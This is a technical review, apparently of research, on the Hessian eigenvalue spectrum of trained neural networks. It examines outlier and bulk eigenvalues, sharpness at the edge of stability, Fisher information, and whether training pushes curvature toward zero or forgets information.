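Here g is the gradient the image would produce under that label, and w is the probability the network gives the label, divided by the number of images. With three classes there are nine groups of gradients, one for each pair of true class and supposed label. After training, the average gradient is close to zero in the three groups where the supposed label is correct, because the network already predicts that label.

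When a network correctly and confidently classifies a cat image, the derivative of the loss with respect to its three outputs (cat, dog, truck) is about (1, −1, 0) if we suppose the label is "dog" and (1, 0, −1) if we suppose it is "truck". Their average is (1, −½, −½), which has a squared length of 1.5. Each differs from the average by a vector with a squared length of only 0.5. The gradient therefore depends more on the true class than on which wrong label we suppose.

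We can count the resulting eigenvalues in the last layer of a network with three classes. Suppose that all images of a class have the same features (the activations that enter the last layer), and that the three feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose also that the network gives 98% to the true class and 1% to each of the others. For each class, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has eigenvalues of 0.0294, 0.01 and 0. Averaging over the classes divides these by three, so the last layer has three eigenvalues of about 0.0098, three of about 0.0033, and the rest are zero. With K classes, the same calculation gives K large eigenvalues and K(K − 2) that are about K times smaller.

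Papyan found this pattern in real networks, with K(K − 1) outliers in the second group and K² in total. The extra K come from the groups where the supposed label is the true one, and they are too small to appear in Papyan's plots. Papyan tested the explanation on a VGG-11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, removing one part of the Gauss-Newton term at a time. Removing the class means eliminated the ten outliers. Removing the variation between supposed labels eliminated the second group, and removing the variation between individual images eliminated the main bulk of the Gauss-Newton term. One would expect this last part to contain the details that only a few images need.

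### Neural collapse

The last-layer example gave every image in a class the same features. Real classifiers come close to this if training continues long after they fit their training images. Each class's features gather around their mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart, and the last layer's weights line up with them. Researchers described this pattern, called neural collapse, in 2020 and have since found it in earlier layers too.

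Garrod and Keating (2026), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, derive the outliers from neural collapse. They keep only the last few layers of the network and replace the earlier ones with free variables, so the optimiser can choose any feature vector for each training image. Dang and colleagues proved in 2023 that the best solutions of such a model collapse, given squared error, weak enough weight decay and linear layers. Garrod and Keating prove that, at these solutions, the Hessian of each layer before the last has exactly K² non-zero eigenvalues. Each eigenvector combines one class mean from the layer's output with one from its input, which gives K × K combinations. The within-class part vanishes because images of the same class have identical features. The K² eigenvalues are all equal with squared error, and Garrod and Keating also show that the separate second group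 appears with cross-entropy.

In one of several fully connected layers at the end of a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST, 100 outliers emerged early in training, and the predicted eigenvectors closely matched the real ones. The proof for the full Hessian requires the number of collapsed layers to grow without limit while weight decay shrinks. With ReLU layers, collapse often occurs but is not always the best solution.

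Neural collapse resembles forgetting, since differences between two cat images disappear from the last layers. But complete collapse also requires the earlier layers to memorise any wrong labels, because the features of a cat photograph labelled "truck" would have to end up at the truck mean.

### What the outliers count

The number of classes does not always determine the number of outliers. In *High-Dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2024) first studied a one-layer classifier on points from k Gaussian clusters, one per class. They proved that the Hessian block for each class's weights has k outliers, whose eigenvectors lie close to the space spanned by the k class means. This holds even at random starting weights.

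They then used two labels and four clusters, with each label covering two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, a task that needs a two-layer network. When SGD found the best classifier, the second layer's block had four outliers, one per cluster rather than per label. When SGD got stuck at a poor classifier, it had fewer. Regression has no classes, and Arjevani finds that the number of outliers in a single-output network is proportional to the number of input dimensions. The pattern of one outlier per class therefore seems to hold where classes are the main thing that examples share.

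### Too few examples for so many weights

The simplest explanation of the bulk is that the network has more weights than its examples can constrain. The rank argument guarantees that at least 98% of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are zero for the 28-million-weight VGG-11, but it guarantees a much smaller share for smaller networks. The ResNet-32 that Ghorbani and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 has 460,000 weights, and 50,000 images with ten classes allow a rank of up to 450,000 (nine per image). The argument therefore guarantees only about 10,000 zeros, or 2% of the eigenvalues, but more than 99.99% were close to zero at the resolution of their method.

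Arjevani finds the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues both when the examples far outnumber the weights and in the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution, as if there were unlimited examples. A shortage of examples can therefore add zero eigenvalues, but the bulk doesn't depend on it.

Another way of counting does not involve the number of examples. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) studies deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and only multiply matrices. The rank of their Gauss-Newton term is

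q(r + K − q),

where r is the number of independent directions in the inputs, K is the number of outputs, and q is the smallest of r, K and the hidden layers' widths. With 784 independent inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, the network has 89,400 weights, but the rank is 10 × (784 + 10 − 10) = 7,840. At least 91% of the eigenvalues are zero, however many images there are. The reason is that the whole network computes a single matrix with 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries, so the weights can change its output in only 7,840 independent ways. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives an upper bound of the same form for convolutional networks.

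### Confident predictions

Under cross-entropy, confident predictions shrink the Gauss-Newton term. With two classes, each image's contribution scales with p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the contribution falls by a factor of about 240 if the derivatives of the network's outputs stay the same.

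This also gives a few uncertain images a large influence. If the predicted probability is 0.6 for 500 of 50,000 images and 0.999 for the rest, the 500 contribute about 71% of the total curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton term of a well-trained classifier may therefore mostly describe the images with the least confident predictions.

Confidence alone doesn't explain why the spectrum splits. If predictions become equally confident on all images, the outliers shrink along with the bulk and their ratio stays the same. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun found the same split with squared error, whose second derivative with respect to the network's output is constant and so doesn't depend on confidence. A bulk also exists at random starting weights, before training has made the predictions confident.

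As a network becomes more confident, Hessian eigenvalues can shrink, which can look like forgetting. Suppose it memorises a mislabelled image and raises the probability of the wrong label from 0.6 to 0.999. The curvature falls by a factor of 240 along directions where only this image contributes to it.

### The residual term

With squared error, the residual term shrinks toward zero as the network fits its examples, while the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output stays constant. The rank arguments therefore eventually apply to the whole Hessian.

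With cross-entropy, the residual and Gauss-Newton terms can shrink together. As the probability p of the correct class rises from 0.6 to 0.999, the error, which scales the residual term, falls from 0.4 to 0.001, and the corresponding factor in the Gauss-Newton term falls from 0.24 to about 0.001. Close to a perfect fit, both factors are almost equal to 1 − p. This may be why Papyan found that the residual term was never negligible in VGG-11, even after hundreds of epochs.

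Garrod and Keating's calculation also suggests a reason for the shape of the residual spectrum. A ReLU network's outputs are piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer, so their second derivatives with respect to weights in the same layer are zero. The residual term therefore has a zero diagonal, and its eigenvalues must sum to zero. This fits the almost symmetric spectrum that Papyan measured in a VGG-11, although the argument doesn't strictly cover that network's batch normalisation.

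Arjevani points out that these zeros partly depend on how programs compute derivatives. Automatic differentiation ignores the kink in a ReLU at zero, but averaged over many inputs, the kink produces real curvature. For an output ReLU(x − w), with x from a standard normal distribution, automatic differentiation gives a second derivative of 0 with respect to w, but the second derivative of the average output at w = 0 is about 0.40. Measured Hessians of ReLU networks can therefore differ from the Hessian of the expected loss, however many examples one uses. Arjevani includes the curvature from the kinks and still proves that many eigenvalues are zero.

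### Redundant weights

Many flat directions exist because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network with weights a and b multiplies its input by ab, and the correct multiplier is 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, every entry of the Hessian is 1 and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising a and lowering b by equal amounts. The curve ab = 1 starts out in this direction, and moving along it, for example to a = 2 and b = ½, leaves the output unchanged. The position on the curve therefore holds no information about the data, and changing it causes no forgetting.

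Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two weight matrices of a two-layer linear network leaves the output unchanged. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, use this symmetry to construct the zero eigenvectors explicitly. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, the network has 460 weights. At a perfect fit, 400 eigenvalues are exactly zero and 60 are not.

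A ReLU between the layers removes most of this freedom. To see what happens to the 400 zeros, Kühn and Rosenow introduced the ReLU gradually, using an activation that multiplies negative inputs by 1 − ε, so the network is linear at ε = 0 and an ordinary ReLU network at ε = 1. Twenty eigenvalues stayed at zero throughout, because one can still double the weights going into a hidden unit and halve those coming out without changing the network's output. Nearly all the others grew in proportion to ε² and remained small. Three became outliers too, because a ReLU's output is never negative and the gradients therefore have a non-zero mean. At ε = 1 there were 63 large eigenvalues, with only a small gap between them and the rest.

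They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10, using a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units and 410,880 weights. They rescaled the inputs so that the 100 directions in which the images vary most had equal variance and the rest had far less. Without the ReLUs, the network is linear and has 900 directions of high curvature, which is 100 input directions times nine output directions. There are nine output directions rather than ten because adding the same number to all ten outputs doesn't change the softmax. Of the other 409,980 directions, 383,232 are flat because the weights are redundant, and 26,748 are nearly flat because the inputs hardly vary in the corresponding directions.

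A random direction would lie 99.8% within this flat space, so finding most of the bulk there proves little. It is more informative that the ReLU network's 900 leading eigenvectors, apart from nine outliers, lay almost entirely outside it. The leading 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95% of the 900 predicted directions, so the remaining 400,000 or so lie almost entirely within the flat space. The network reached only 53% test accuracy, which is normal for this kind of network on CIFAR-10. Without the rescaling, the step at 900 was less sharp.

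Redundancy can also make some Hessian eigenvalues of a ReLU network exactly zero, even when the network fits its data poorly. Arjevani gives the example of a network with d inputs, two hidden layers of d units and one output. When the second hidden layer's weights and biases are all positive, its ReLUs are always active, so the last two layers act as a single linear map. For almost all such parameter values, at least d(d − 1) eigenvalues are zero. With d = 10, that is at least 90 of the 231 eigenvalues. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation, removes these zeros.

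### Random-matrix accounts

Large random matrices have predictable spectra, so researchers have tried to use them to derive the Hessian's spectrum. Pennington and Bahri (2017) assumed that the Gauss-Newton term has the eigenvalue distribution of a random covariance matrix and that the residual term has that of a random symmetric matrix, which is a semicircle around zero. They then calculated the spectrum of the sum. Later models added a few large eigenvalues to represent the outliers. In these models, a bulk appears without any learning or forgetting.

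Ben Arous and colleagues note that most of this work describes the Hessian at one fixed point, usually the random starting weights. Arjevani objects that the models usually need very large networks, but the split already appears in networks with 18 weights. Arjevani also objects that assuming a random model that can produce a bulk and outliers does not explain why a particular trained network has the ones it has.

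*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) calculates the bulk and the outliers of the Hessian's spectrum after any fixed number of gradient descent steps, for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on only a few hidden directions. When there are enough examples per input dimension, an outlier with a negative eigenvalue appears, and its eigenvector points partly toward a hidden direction. For a single GeLU neuron learning to square a hidden coordinate, the threshold is about six examples per input dimension. The proofs cover only the spectrum. Montanari and Wang hypothesise that the network then learns the hidden direction by following this eigenvector, and their simulations support this.

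### A more symmetric network nearby

Arjevani's explanation also relies on symmetry, but not only on redundant weights. In the networks Arjevani studies, exact continuous symmetries of the loss, such as rescaling hidden units, generally account for a vanishing share of the zero eigenvalues. Arjevani instead looks for a slightly different setting with more symmetry, such as the same network without some of its biases, or the same dataset with its classes arranged more evenly. The spectrum of this reference setting is easier to calculate, and the original spectrum is a slightly perturbed version of it.

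Symmetry between classes makes eigenvalues repeat. Suppose there are three directions in weight space, one per class, with a curvature of 1 along each and a second derivative of 0.2 between each pair. The classes are interchangeable, so swapping two of them turns any eigenvector into one with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are 1.4, for moving along all three directions together, and 0.8 twice, for moves that raise some classes and lower others. If the classes differ slightly, with curvatures of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, the eigenvalues become 1.41, 0.85 and 0.74, so the repeated eigenvalue has split in two. With K classes, the repeated eigenvalue would appear K − 1 times and split into K − 1 outliers.

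Arjevani proves results of this kind for the Gaussian clusters that Sagun and colleagues used. The reference dataset for K clusters with random centres has perpendicular centres instead. The network has three layers, no biases and 8K² weights. At the solutions Arjevani studies, only 2K − 1 eigenvalues stay clearly away from zero as K grows, which is 29 out of 1,800 for 15 clusters. The near-zero eigenvalues come from directions that barely respond to the data, and with 15 clusters a repeated eigenvalue splits into 14 outliers.

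In the smallest case, which has two clusters and 18 weights, Arjevani analyses the solutions that the Adam optimiser consistently reaches. Twelve of the 18 eigenvalues are exactly zero. When the last layer's biases are restricted, the other six form three pairs of equal values. Lifting the restriction splits two of these pairs, and the larger of the two becomes the two outliers that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun had observed.

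The same method shows that a bulk near zero exists before training. Arjevani averages the Hessian over all random starting weights for a network with two hidden layers of h units. Symmetry makes one small positive eigenvalue of this average repeat at least (h − 1)² times, and that eigenvalue is at most proportional to 1/h. With two inputs, two outputs and h = 100, this accounts for at least 9,801 of 10,602 eigenvalues. Arjevani also proves that, for a single random draw of the weights, the share of eigenvalues near zero approaches 100% as h grows. At least in these networks, forgetting can't have created the initial bulk, though it could still add to it or push it closer to zero.

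For real data the evidence is less direct. In a network trained on MNIST, Arjevani finds approximate symmetries in the hidden features. These produce narrow bands of nearly equal eigenvalues when distances between weights are measured in a way that respects the symmetry, and the bands spread into clusters under the usual measure. The applications to ResNet-18 and transformers are short previews. Arjevani also criticises explanations like Papyan's for breaking a measured spectrum into parts without explaining why those parts arise. The two accounts are still compatible, because classes whose gradients have similar averages are close to interchangeable.

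### Depth

*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gap between large and small eigenvalues can arise without uneven data. In deep linear networks with squared error, the non-zero eigenvalues split into two groups even when the inputs vary equally in every direction and the target treats all its r relevant directions alike. With a uniform starting point, the ratio between the two groups equals the number of layers L.

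The largest eigenvalues occur where every layer contributes curvature. If a change to the network's overall matrix connects an input direction the network already uses to an output direction it already uses, all L layers can make that change, and their contributions add up. If only one of those directions is in use, only one layer can make it. In an example with three layers, ten inputs, 16 outputs, hidden layers of 20 units and r = 4, there were 16 large eigenvalues, 72 smaller ones about a third of their size, and 832 zeros. Replacing the linear layers with tanh layers gave nearly the same ratios for depths from two to seven.

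Deng and colleagues call the 72 smaller eigenvalues the "bulk" and leave the zeros out of their analysis, so their result does not explain why most eigenvalues lie near zero. The data still matters, because the number of large eigenvalues is r², which the target determines. Garrod and Keating's K² outliers fit this pattern, and when they combine the last L layers, the outliers also grow in proportion to L. A ratio of three or seven is far smaller than the gap between the largest eigenvalues and the bulk in trained image classifiers, and depth accounts for only a small part of that gap in this analysis.

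## Does training itself push eigenvalues toward zero?

Much of the bulk exists at random starting weights, so the forgetting hypothesis holds only if training enlarges the bulk or pushes it closer to zero. Few studies have measured the whole spectrum repeatedly during training, because each measurement takes a lot of computation. Most track only the largest eigenvalue or the sum of all the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue usually grows, sometimes several hundredfold, before it levels off or falls.

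### The first epochs

The large negative eigenvalues that Ghorbani and colleagues observed disappear early in training, while the largest positive ones grow. In *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) tracked the ten largest eigenvalues in a four-layer convolutional network (SimpleCNN) and a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, both trained on CIFAR-10. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, all ten grew quickly in the first epochs, peaked and then declined fairly steadily. Larger learning rates and smaller batches gave lower and earlier peaks.

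To find out what stops the growth, they looked at the SGD step along the sharpest direction, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. During the first six epochs, at a learning rate of 0.01, they kept only that part of each step and rescaled it. In SimpleCNN, a quarter or half of the step lowered the loss by about 2%, while twice the step raised it by 2.1% and four times the step by 11.1%. ResNet-32 behaved similarly. The actual steps were therefore too long to land at the bottom of the valley, and the weights jumped from one side to the other.

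This overshooting keeps the sharpness down. When Jastrzębski and colleagues removed the component along the sharpest direction from every step, SimpleCNN reached a similar loss in a sharper region. When they cut the learning rate a hundredfold only along the 20 sharpest directions of ResNet-32, the largest eigenvalue climbed to about 8,000, compared with about 150 under ordinary SGD.

### A limit set by the learning rate

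The learning rate, η, sets a limit on curvature. If the loss along one direction is ½λx², a gradient step turns x into x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x, so x grows in size with every step if λ is greater than 2/η. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of 0.21 multiplies a by −1.1 at each step, so a alternates in sign and diverges. The same learning rate multiplies b by 0.9979, so b shrinks slowly toward zero.

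Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, built a model of early training around this limit. They assumed that sharpness rises until SGD becomes unstable along the sharpest direction, and named the moment when this happens the break-even point. For batches of S examples out of N, SGD is stable if

(1 − ηλ)² + s²η²(N − S)/(S(N − 1)) ≤ 1,

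where λ is the sharpness and s² is the variance, from example to example, of the curvature along that direction. With the full batch the second term is zero and the limit is 2/η. Smaller batches lower it. If η is 0.1, s is 60 and the training set is large, the limit is 20 for the full batch, 18 for batches of 100 and about 15 for batches of 50.

In their experiments with SimpleCNN on CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked early, at about 60% training accuracy. The peak was 26.27 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 211.17 with a learning rate of 0.01. Both values are above 2/η (20 and 200), although in the model the limit for SGD is below 2/η. One possible reason is that they estimated sharpness on a small part of the training set, which tends to overstate the largest eigenvalue.

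Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, removed the effect of batches by using the whole training set at every step. They found that sharpness tends to keep rising while it is below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reaches 2/η, it hovers at or just above that value, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. They call this the edge of stability.

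Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, sharpness rose almost throughout training and never reached 600. With a learning rate of 0.01, it reached 200. The weights then swung more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training recovered without intervention. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new limit of 300, so the higher learning rate had been limiting it.

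Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a numerical method that approximates infinitely small steps, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would have needed a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the limit throughout. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, it finished training in 329 steps.

Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on small datasets, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain why it happens. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) gives a partial explanation for two-layer linear networks. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, sharpness is roughly the sum of the squared spectral norms of the two layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. In the smallest example,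 the loss ½(ab − 1)², the non-zero Hessian eigenvalue at a perfect fit is a² + b². Sharpness therefore follows the size of the weights, which first shrink as the outputs align with the labels and then grow. This fits the brief early dip in sharpness that often precedes progressive sharpening.

### Training with random batches

With SGD, sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Suppose the loss on half the training examples has a curvature of 30 along some direction, the loss on the other half has none, and all the losses have a minimum at the same point. The full Hessian has a curvature of 15 there, below the 2/η limit of 20 for a learning rate of 0.1, and each full-batch step halves the distance to the minimum. With batches of one example, each step either overshoots to twice the distance or leaves it unchanged. The squared distance then grows by a factor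 of 2.5 per step on average, so SGD diverges where full-batch training converges.

*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024; substantially revised 2025) proposes a measure that captures this, called batch sharpness. It is the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on those with larger gradients. In the example it is 30. Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. At every batch size, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. When it reached that level, the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian stopped growing, at a value below 2/η. If they then raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size, the loss spiked, even though this eigenvalue was below 2/η both before and after the change.

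Why sharpness settles where it does is still in dispute. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend a 2023 explanation of full-batch training by Damian and colleagues:

1. Each gradient step raises sharpness by ηα on average, where α is the rate of progressive sharpening.
2. If the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, the third-order term of the loss lowers sharpness by ηβx²/2 per step, where β measures how strong this effect is. The two effects balance when x² averages 2α/β.
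3. Gradient noise adds η²σ² to x² at every step, where σ² is its variance along the sharpest direction. For x² to keep the same average, the swings must shrink between these kicks, which requires a sharpness below 2/η.

The resulting gap below 2/η is ηβσ²/(4α). In a tanh network with a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. The formula predicts that the gap is inversely proportional to batch size, but in the tanh network the gap shrank slightly faster than that as batch size increased.

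Andreyev and Beneventano's results are hard to reconcile with this account. Across several networks and learning rates, they found no single power law linking the gap to batch size. When they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, sharpness still rose to 2/η. It levelled off lower only when the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, which also changes the curvature from step to step. This suggests that gradient noise alone does not keep sharpness below 2/η, and that differences in curvature between batches matter too.

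Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next, has different effects in full-batch training and SGD. In full-batch training, Cohen and colleagues showed that the usual form of momentum raises the limit from 2/η to (2 + 2m)/η, where m is the fraction carried over. With SGD, Jastrzębski and colleagues had found in 2018 that more momentum lowers the peak. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also cautions against inferring from an oscillating loss that training has reached the limit, because SGD's loss can oscillate for other reasons.

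### The late fall

Under cross-entropy, sharpness often drops near the end of training. Cohen and colleagues traced this to the network's growing confidence, which shrinks the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Once a network classifies most images correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its last layer. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cars and tracked the Gauss-Newton term with and without this second derivative. The largest eigenvalue of the full term fell at the end, as did that of the Hessian, but it kept rising when the second derivative was left out. The network's outputs were therefore becoming more sensitive to the weights even as the loss became flatter.

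With squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is constant, and sharpness doesn't show this drop. If sharpness fell because the network discarded unneeded details, the drop should not depend so much on the loss function. But the confidence explanation doesn't fit a result from Cohen and colleagues, who trained with cross-entropy and batches of eight and saw sharpness fall for most of the run, starting when training accuracy was only 66%.

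The late fall may also explain why Ghorbani and colleagues saw the large eigenvalues shrink after a cut in the learning rate, whereas Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness rise. Jastrzębski and colleagues had tested the timing of the cut in 2018 by training at a learning rate of 0.1 for 10, 20, 40 or 80 epochs before lowering it to 0.01. Curvature could grow or decay after the cut, and it grew when the first stage was short. A network that is already confident at the time of the cut has less room to sharpen.

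### The rise and fall of Fisher information

The strongest case that training discards information comes from Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. Their experiment was inspired by animals. A kitten deprived of sight in one eye during a short period after birth never fully recovers. To imitate a cataract, they trained a convolutional network on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then on sharp images for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage around epoch 30, and little or none late in training. Flipping the images upside down instead of blurring them caused no lasting harm.

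They then tracked the trace of the Fisher information matrix in networks trained on normal images. The trace rose sharply at first, then fell once test accuracy began to level off, though accuracy kept improving slightly. The network was most vulnerable to blur when the trace was high. Achille and colleagues interpret the trace as the amount of information in the weights, because a low value means small weight changes hardly alter the predictions. They call the first phase memorisation and the second "reorganization" or "forgetting", in which the network discards details that the task does not need.

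The forgetting hypothesis predicts this fall in the trace, but so does growing confidence. The Fisher matrix of these classifiers is the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian, so it shrinks as the network becomes more confident, even if the network still fits every image it has memorised. Papyan saw the same rise and fall in the Gauss-Newton term of VGG-11. The trace also can't show whether the fall came from the outlying eigenvalues or the bulk. Establishing forgetting would require testing whether the network loses particular things it had learned.

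Critical periods do not require a forgetting phase either. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds them in linear networks with several input pathways that compete to learn the same features. The strength of the critical periods depends on the network's depth and the structure of the data.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, studied the early rise by training a Wide ResNet on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At a learning rate of 0.001, the Fisher trace rose sharply early in training and the network overfitted badly, which did not happen at 0.0316. They called the jump catastrophic because of its effect on generalisation. To test whether the trace was responsible, they added a penalty on it to the loss. For each batch, they drew labels from the network's own predictions, computed the gradient for those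 labels and penalised its squared length.

With the penalty, networks trained at too low a learning rate matched or beat those trained at the best rate. Without the penalty, SimpleCNN reached 71.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the low rate and 76.9% at the best rate. With it, the low rate reached 79.7%. The penalty helped much less when introduced late in training. In another experiment, two ResNets were trained for 20 epochs, one with a low Fisher trace and one with a high trace, and then eight copies of each continued training under identical settings. The copies that started from the high trace always ended in sharper minima.

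They then added data noise by replacing 25% or 50% of the CIFAR-100 training labels with random ones. The table gives test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. Mixup, a standard remedy for wrong labels, trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Random labels | Network | No remedy | Mixup | Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | VGG-11 | 41.7% | 52.3% | 60.2% |
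| 25% | ResNet-52 | 53.3% | 61.6% | 58.3% |
| 50% | VGG-11 | 30.1% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| 50% | ResNet-52 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 48.0% |

Early in training, a network's predictions are close to random, so a label drawn from them resembles a wrong label. Penalising the gradient computed with drawn labels therefore also shrinks the gradients of mislabelled images, and the network learns them more slowly. When Jastrzębski and colleagues compared networks with equal accuracy on the correctly labelled images, those with the penalty had fitted fewer of the wrong labels. This links low curvature with less memorisation through slower learning, but doesn't show that the network memorised the wrong labels and later forgot them.

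### Which eigenvalues grow and which shrink

The large eigenvalues change the most during training. Cohen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue and the next few rise until they level off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This limit does not explain why the small eigenvalues end up near zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent would be just as stable if every eigenvalue in the bulk were 1 instead of 0.001.

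In their 2020 break-even paper, Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the cap on the largest eigenvalue also narrows the gap between large and small eigenvalues. They argue that instability along the sharpest direction limits the largest eigenvalue more than the others, so a larger learning rate should bring the smallest non-zero eigenvalue closer to the largest. For SimpleCNN, the highest ratio of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue to the largest during training was 0.37 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.24 at 0.01. However, they measured this on the covariance of batch gradients and left the same test on the Hessian to future work.

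Training barely affects the bulk of the spectrum in some theoretical models and shrinks it in others. In the two-layer networks that Montanari and Wang analyse, the bulk after any fixed number of gradient steps has the shape it would have if the weights were independent of the training inputs. Fitting those inputs only adds outliers to the spectrum. In the deep linear networks of Deng and colleagues, one group of eigenvalues decays exponentially toward zero during training. These eigenvalues belong to combinations of input and output directions that the target does not use, so the decay removes something left over from the starting weights rather than something learned from the data.

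There is less evidence for trained classifiers, because most estimates of the full spectrum are too coarse to show a slow drift toward zero within the bulk. Meterez and colleagues measured a much finer spectrum for a transformer and found it stable late in training, but this doesn't show what happened in the first half of the run.

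## Do the weights learn along the large eigenvalues or in the bulk?

According to the forgetting hypothesis, the steep directions hold what many examples share, and the flat ones hold dispensable details. If that division were strict, training would make its progress along the outlier directions, and freezing the weights along the bulk directions would do little harm. Early measurements of the gradient seemed to support this, but experiments that confined training to one part of weight space found nearly the opposite.

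### Most of the gradient lies in a few directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, split the gradient g into two parts. One part, g_top, lies in the space spanned by the top K eigenvectors, meaning those with the K largest eigenvalues, where K is the number of classes. The other part is everything else. The share of the gradient in the top directions is

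f = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖².

They used SGD to train a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three, f started small and rose close to 1 early in training. For comparison, the MNIST network has about 90,000 weights, so a random vector would have only about 0.01% of its squared length in the top ten directions. After about 100 steps, the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors changed little, although single eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The space spanned by the next ten kept changing.

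Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen almost entirely in this small space. A small gradient step −ηg changes the loss by about −η‖g‖², so if nearly all of g lies in the top directions, a step along g_top, the part of g in those directions, should lower the loss almost as much. They warned that taking such steps repeatedly could change the course of training, and left testing this to others.

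One of their results already suggested that the top directions are not used only for general features. When they randomly permuted the MNIST labels, so that the network could only memorise them, the Hessian still had ten large eigenvalues and the gradient still lay mostly in the top directions. Their stand-in for f, the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, was 0.86, compared with about 0.96 in similar networks with correct labels.

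### Training with part of each step removed

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the test on three small networks:

- a three-layer fully connected network (MLP) with 200 units per layer, on 5,000 MNIST digits (MNIST-5k)
- a three-layer convolutional network (CNN), on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR10-5k)
- a two-layer transformer, on 1,000 sentences from SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences marked positive or negative (SST2-1k)

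The experiments used squared error, batches of 50, and learning rates of 0.01 for the MLP and 0.001 for the other two networks. These rates were low enough to keep sharpness below its stability limit.

They ran ordinary SGD until the top part of the gradient had at least 95% of the gradient's length, on a moving average. They then switched to one of two modified optimisers. Dom-SGD, or top-only SGD, keeps only the part of each batch gradient that lies along the top eigenvectors. Bulk-SGD, or bulk-only SGD, removes that part and keeps the rest. They recomputed the top eigenvectors at every step of top-only training.

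With top-only SGD, the loss stopped falling in all three networks and eventually rose slowly. With bulk-only SGD, it fell about as fast as with ordinary SGD, even though the projection had removed most of each step. At the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the CNN and 69% for the transformer, so the networks still had plenty to learn. Top-only training also failed with cross-entropy, in a VGG-11 and a ResNet-8, and with momentum and Adam.

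A network could lower its training loss on 5,000 images by memorising them, so test accuracy matters too. In a preliminary experiment on the full MNIST dataset, Song and colleagues found that bulk-only SGD improved test accuracy as much as ordinary SGD, while top-only SGD did not improve it. At least on MNIST, then, what the network learned outside the top directions carried over to new images.

### How a large gradient can do no useful work

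In the two-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.2, the steep weight, a, keeps jumping from 1 to −1 and back. Its gradient always has size 10, but its part of the loss stays at 5.

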